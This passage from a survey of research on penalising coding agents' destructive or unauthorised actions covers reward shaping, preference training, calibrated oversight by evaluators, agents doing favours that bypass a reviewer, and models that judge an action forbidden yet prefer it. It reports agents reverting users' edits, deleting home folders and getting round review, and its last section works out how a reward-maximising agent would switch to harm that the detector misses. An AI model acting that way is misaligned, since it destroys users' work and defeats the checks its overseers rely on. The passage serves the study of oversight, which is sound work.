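Restricting an agent's access does not protect the files it has to edit, so developers have also tried penalising destructive or unauthorised actions, either during training or each time the agent chooses an action.

### Rewards for keeping the user's edits

Users often keep editing files while a coding agent is working on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across such edits. Harmless-sounding instructions can lead to this damage. For example, an agent told to "reset the branch" may run a command that discards all the user's uncommitted changes.

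OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the model's reinforcement learning. This user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI trained the next two coding models in the same way. It also added instructions to the Codex CLI so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026).

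Rewarding the agent by b for leaving the user's edits alone leads to the same choices as penalizing it by b for reverting them, because the two differ only by a constant. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1, and reverting the edits raises the chance of passing from 70% to 90%. The agent then gains by reverting only if b is less than 0.2. The baseline for this penalty has to include the user's edits. Otherwise the agent could lower its penalty by undoing them, like the gridworld agent that took the dish off the belt.

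To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. If the score is the share of trials passed, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed about one in four. The comparison does not include an otherwise identical model trained without the simulated user, so other changes between the models may explain some of the improvement.

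The reward also covers only one kind of damage. Leaving a conflicting edit in place is a different skill from checking which folder a variable refers to. That check is the step that went wrong when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' home folders.

### Learning from wrong actions

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small models learn better if they also see examples of what not to do. They built a simulated office and labeled each tool according to whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes an irreversible change. They call the last group destructive and include sending an email in it, because the recipients have read it. A program replays the agent's calls and checks that the agent asked for confirmation before every destructive call, did not repeat actions such as payments, and read data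 before changing it.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to imitate correct runs. This training reduced the number of destructive calls it made without confirmation in 498 office tasks from 94 to zero.

They then continued training on 7,580 pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, such as asking before a deletion and deleting immediately. They compared three methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the wrong step. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers it, but less strongly once the wrong step has become much less likely than it was at the start. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the right step more likely relative to the wrong one. They also trained a control model for the same number of extra training steps on correct examples only.

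The table shows how the models did on harder office tasks and on 547 tasks in an online shop, whose tools had not appeared in training.

| Model | Harder office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Destructive calls without confirmation in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any training | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| control (correct examples only) | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
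| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the learning comes from the correct examples, since none of the three methods completed more tasks than the control. DPO cut unconfirmed destructive calls from 24 to 5, but it also cut the share of completed shop tasks by 16.6 percentage points. The untrained model made 7 such calls and completed more shop tasks than the DPO model. In the shop, DPO therefore mostly reversed the increase in these calls caused by training on correct office runs.

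The trained models lost their caution in the shop because they had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools, and the shop's tools had different names. When the task was to buy something, they paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases. Unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 19 after the researchers added each tool's effect to its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

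Wrong examples caused a similar error. One type of training pair discouraged the model from handling items one at a time when a tool could process them together. After unlikelihood training on all the pairs, its success rate at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

The experiment is a weak test of penalties for destructive actions because the pairs covered 18 kinds of mistake, and at most 400 of the 7,580 pairs concerned acting without confirmation. Larger models may also generalise better from office tools to a shop.

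### Evaluators that hold an agent back

Another approach leaves the agent's training unchanged and changes how a system picks among the actions the agent proposes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, describes one such method, Calibrated Collective Oversight. It descends from AUP but replaces the Q-values for auxiliary rewards with evaluators' scores. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that scores an action.

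The agent supplies a list of possible actions and a utility U for each. The list always includes a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing or asking a person. In situation s, the system picks the action a with the highest

U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i. The sum is the evaluators' total deviation from the default. For the full disk, three evaluators might give scores from 0 to 10 for the safety of the data, for staying within the task and for permission (all numbers invented):

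| Action | Utility | Evaluators' scores | Deviation | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report the problem and ask (default) | 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| clear own caches | 5 | 8, 9, 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| raise quota with stored credential | 8 | 9, 7, 2 | 9 | 8 | −1 | −28 |

The agent clears its caches when λ is between 0.375 and 3. Here, one of the evaluators can score permission directly, whereas AUP could not take it into account.

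Like AUP, the method also penalises any difference from the default, including improvements, which is harder to justify here. An action that all three evaluators score 10 has a deviation of 3, even though they consider it safer than the default. AUP penalises gains because they might help an agent avoid correction, but that reason does not apply to a gain in safety.

### Adjusting the penalty weight

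After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the penalty weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

The designer chooses the step size η and the target α, which is the acceptable average loss. The rule for updating λ is nearly the same as the one for the Lagrange multiplier in constrained training, but the system applies it while the agent is in use. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase.

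The bound on the average loss follows in three steps:

1. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss over the first t + 1 actions is α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η · (t + 1)).
2. There is a level λ̄ at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility. From there on the system always picks the default, which causes no loss, so λ falls again. Since one update can raise λ by at most η, it never exceeds λ̄ + η.
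3. Substituting this maximum gives

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

If λ̄ = 2 and λ starts at 0, the bound for a 5% target is 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for an agent's first hundred actions.

The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them. It does assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, that λ starts no higher than λ̄ + η, that the default never causes harm, and that the system observes the exact loss immediately after each action. It also assumes that the evaluators score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. No value of λ rules out a harmful action that they score exactly like the default, and λ has to be very large if the scores barely differ. For a harmful action whose utility is 6 higher than the default's,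 λ = 3 is enough if the deviation is 2, but λ has to reach 60 if the deviation is 0.1.

Overman and Bayati extend the proof to late and noisy observations. If every loss becomes known within D steps, the bound rises by only D/(t + 1). The effect of random errors that average out to zero also shrinks over time, but the effect of systematic errors does not. For example, if a monitor misses half of all harmful actions, a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a real rate of 10%.

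The rule keeps lowering λ, which gives the agent more freedom, until harm occurs or no riskier action is attractive, so it does not minimize harm. As written, the rule can even lower λ below zero, which would reward the agent for actions that worry the evaluators. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, and the bound still holds.

### Results in two games

The main test with full game runs used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which the player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful about five possible actions would be in the game. Five evaluators based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and loyalty. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted ethical violations in 13 categories. The default was the action with the fewest violations, and the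 loss was the number of violations above that minimum.

The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game, with the spread that Overman and Bayati report.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | Highest λ | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 ± 8.1 | – | 0.0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 | – |
| target 5% | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 39.5 ± 12.9 | 0.82 | 6.1 ± 1.0% | 316.2 ± 60.9 | 0.89 |
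| target 10% | 10.9 ± 2.7% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 0.57 | 8.2 ± 1.1% | 332.2 ± 41.6 | 0.76 |
| target 15% | 12.7 ± 3.4% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 0.49 | 12.0 ± 3.6% | 343.3 ± 42.5 | 0.71 |
| no penalty | 21.5 ± 8.2% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | – | 30.0 ± 0.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 | – |

The violation rates came close to their targets in both games. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target did not reduce reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target cut violations by 73% and reward by 24%. Violation rates slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, which Overman and Bayati attribute to runs of only 100 steps.

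The zeros in the first row are true by definition, because the loss counts only avoidable violations. The same kind of model call counted violations and determined the default and the loss, so the results show that the method can steer the rate of violations its detector finds, but they don't show how many the detector missed. As defined, the loss can also exceed 1 when an action has several avoidable violations, although the proof requires it to be at most 1.

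In a separate code-repair test, weaker evaluators kept a stronger agent's rate of deliberately harmful changes close to the chosen targets, but the agent solved fewer problems than it did without oversight.

A gridworld experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. An agent crosses a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter, and it harms any in the squares it enters. Over 70 steps in summer, the adjusted penalty led to less harm than the fixed one (61 against 88) and shorter waits. In winter it led to more harm (55 against 19), but the agent also visited more squares (36 against 19). Overman and Bayati see this as the right trade-off for a safer season. Across both seasons, however, the fixed penalty led to slightly less harm in total (107 against 116). The experiment is evidence that an adjusted λ responds to changing conditions, but not that it reduces harm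 overall.

### Harm too rare to learn from

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. Like the multiplier in constrained training, the penalty weight rises only after something has gone wrong. In the long run, a target of 1% allows about ten losses of 1 in every 1,000 actions, whatever caused them. Even if a designer gave minor accidents a loss of 0.001 and a destroyed database a loss of 1, the same target would still allow about ten destroyed databases in every 1,000 actions.

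### Favours between agents

An agent can also do unauthorised damage by helping another agent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents, Alice and Bob, to work on separate tasks in the same code. Each may edit only its own files and must ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer is unavailable, Alice cannot get a change to one of Bob's files approved, but Bob's file permissions allow him to make it for her. This favour, as the researchers call it, bypasses the review that was supposed to authorise the change.

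In the researchers' benchmark, at least one agent did another a favour in 58.8% of runs across four models, even though the agents shared no reward and nobody told them to help each other. In some tasks, the obvious change broke a service that belonged to an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours did harm, but for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the figure was at most 1.4%.

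The researchers then tried to reduce the harm in 200 trap tasks with GPT-6-Luna. In one condition, they penalised favours that harmed the absent team. In two others, an automatic check reported the damage afterwards. One version listed every file edited in the last round, and the other identified the exact change that had caused the failure. The agents kept their message history between tasks, so they could respond to earlier results.

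| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Number of harmful favours | Blocked agent's task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| list of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| exact cause of damage | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

The fourth column can be calculated from the second and third. The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this was partly because the agents cooperated less. But if the agents had done fewer favours without choosing them more carefully, about 62 would still have been harmful, so most of the reduction came from safer changes. Naming the exact cause reduced harmful favours almost as much, without lowering the total number of favours.

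These figures measure harm, not authorisation. Every favour still bypassed the reviewer, including the harmless ones, and the reports of damage made such favours more common. The harm penalty therefore has the same gap as the impact penalty in the full-disk example.

Rules of conduct affected authorisation more directly, and their effect depended on whom they restricted. In related runs, an instruction to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%. Bob could still read Alice's requests in the shared channel and volunteered to help. The share of favours that did harm hardly changed. An instruction to edit only what one's own task required eliminated favours. Bob still completed his own work, but Alice remained blocked until the reviewer returned.

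### Judging an action and choosing it

A penalty would achieve little if it taught an agent to describe an action as forbidden and then take it anyway. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between judgment and action in three open-weight models. They asked each model to judge whether to allow or block a proposed action and, separately, to choose its next action from a list in the same situation. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed actions, without carrying any of them out.

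The main test used 60 situations in which the action would have worked but a stated policy forbade it.

| Model | Judged "block" but preferred the action | Effect of the judgement signal on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 | 2.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 of 60 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 of 60 | 1.0% |

The last column comes from an experiment on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Chen and colleagues found a change to the activations that reliably pushed the model's judgement towards "block". They then made the same change while the model was choosing an action. It had only a few per cent of the effect of an equally large change designed to alter the choice.

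When the models chose, their activations still contained information about which actions were forbidden, but it had little influence on the choice. A simple classifier trained on activations during judgement distinguished permitted from forbidden actions well above chance when applied to activations during choice. When the researchers wrote the verdict "block" into the prompt, however, all three models' preferences shifted strongly.

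This finding is a warning about training that improves only a model's statements about safety. It applies less to the penalties in this section. OpenAI rewarded the model for what it did with the user's edits, DPO was applied to the tool calls themselves, and the harm penalty between agents reduced damage that the tests could detect. Calibrated Collective Oversight avoids the gap between judgement and choice by including the evaluators' scores in the calculation that selects the action. The agent therefore cannot ignore those scores, although it still chooses which actions to propose. Chen and colleagues did not train any model with a penalty, so their experiments do not show whether such training would strengthen the link between judgement and choice.

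### Avoiding the harm or the detector

A penalty applies only to detected harm. Suppose an agent can do a task harmlessly for a reward of 0.6, harmfully in a way the detector notices for 1, or harmfully in a way it misses for 0.9. Once the penalty exceeds 0.1, an agent that maximises reward switches to the undetected method. Measured harm falls to zero while real harm continues, and raising the penalty further changes nothing. If inspectors discover 5% of the hidden harm, a large enough penalty can make the harmless method best, but it has to exceed 6 (0.9 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.6).

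None of these experiments tests whether agents learn to evade a detector in this way. In the benchmark for favours, a favour counted as harmful only if it made the absent team's tests fail, so damage the tests did not cover would have counted as safe. A model trained by OpenAI's method could in principle leave the user's lines in place and add code elsewhere that overrides them.

There is better evidence that a training measure can look perfect while behaviour gets worse. In their first attempt to train models on wrong examples, Kovalenko and Redchych made mistakes in the training formulas. The loss for wrong steps went to zero, as intended, but the models trained with NPO and DPO left 29% to 68% of their tool calls unfinished. The researchers noticed only when they ran the models on new tasks. The formulas had penalised the symbols that end a tool call, so the models had not evaded anything.

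A direct test would be to train the agent against one detector and measure harm with a second detector not used in training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues similarly used an independent judge for chat responses. For agents that edit files, the second detector could compare every file before and after a run, which would be harder to evade than a list of forbidden commands.
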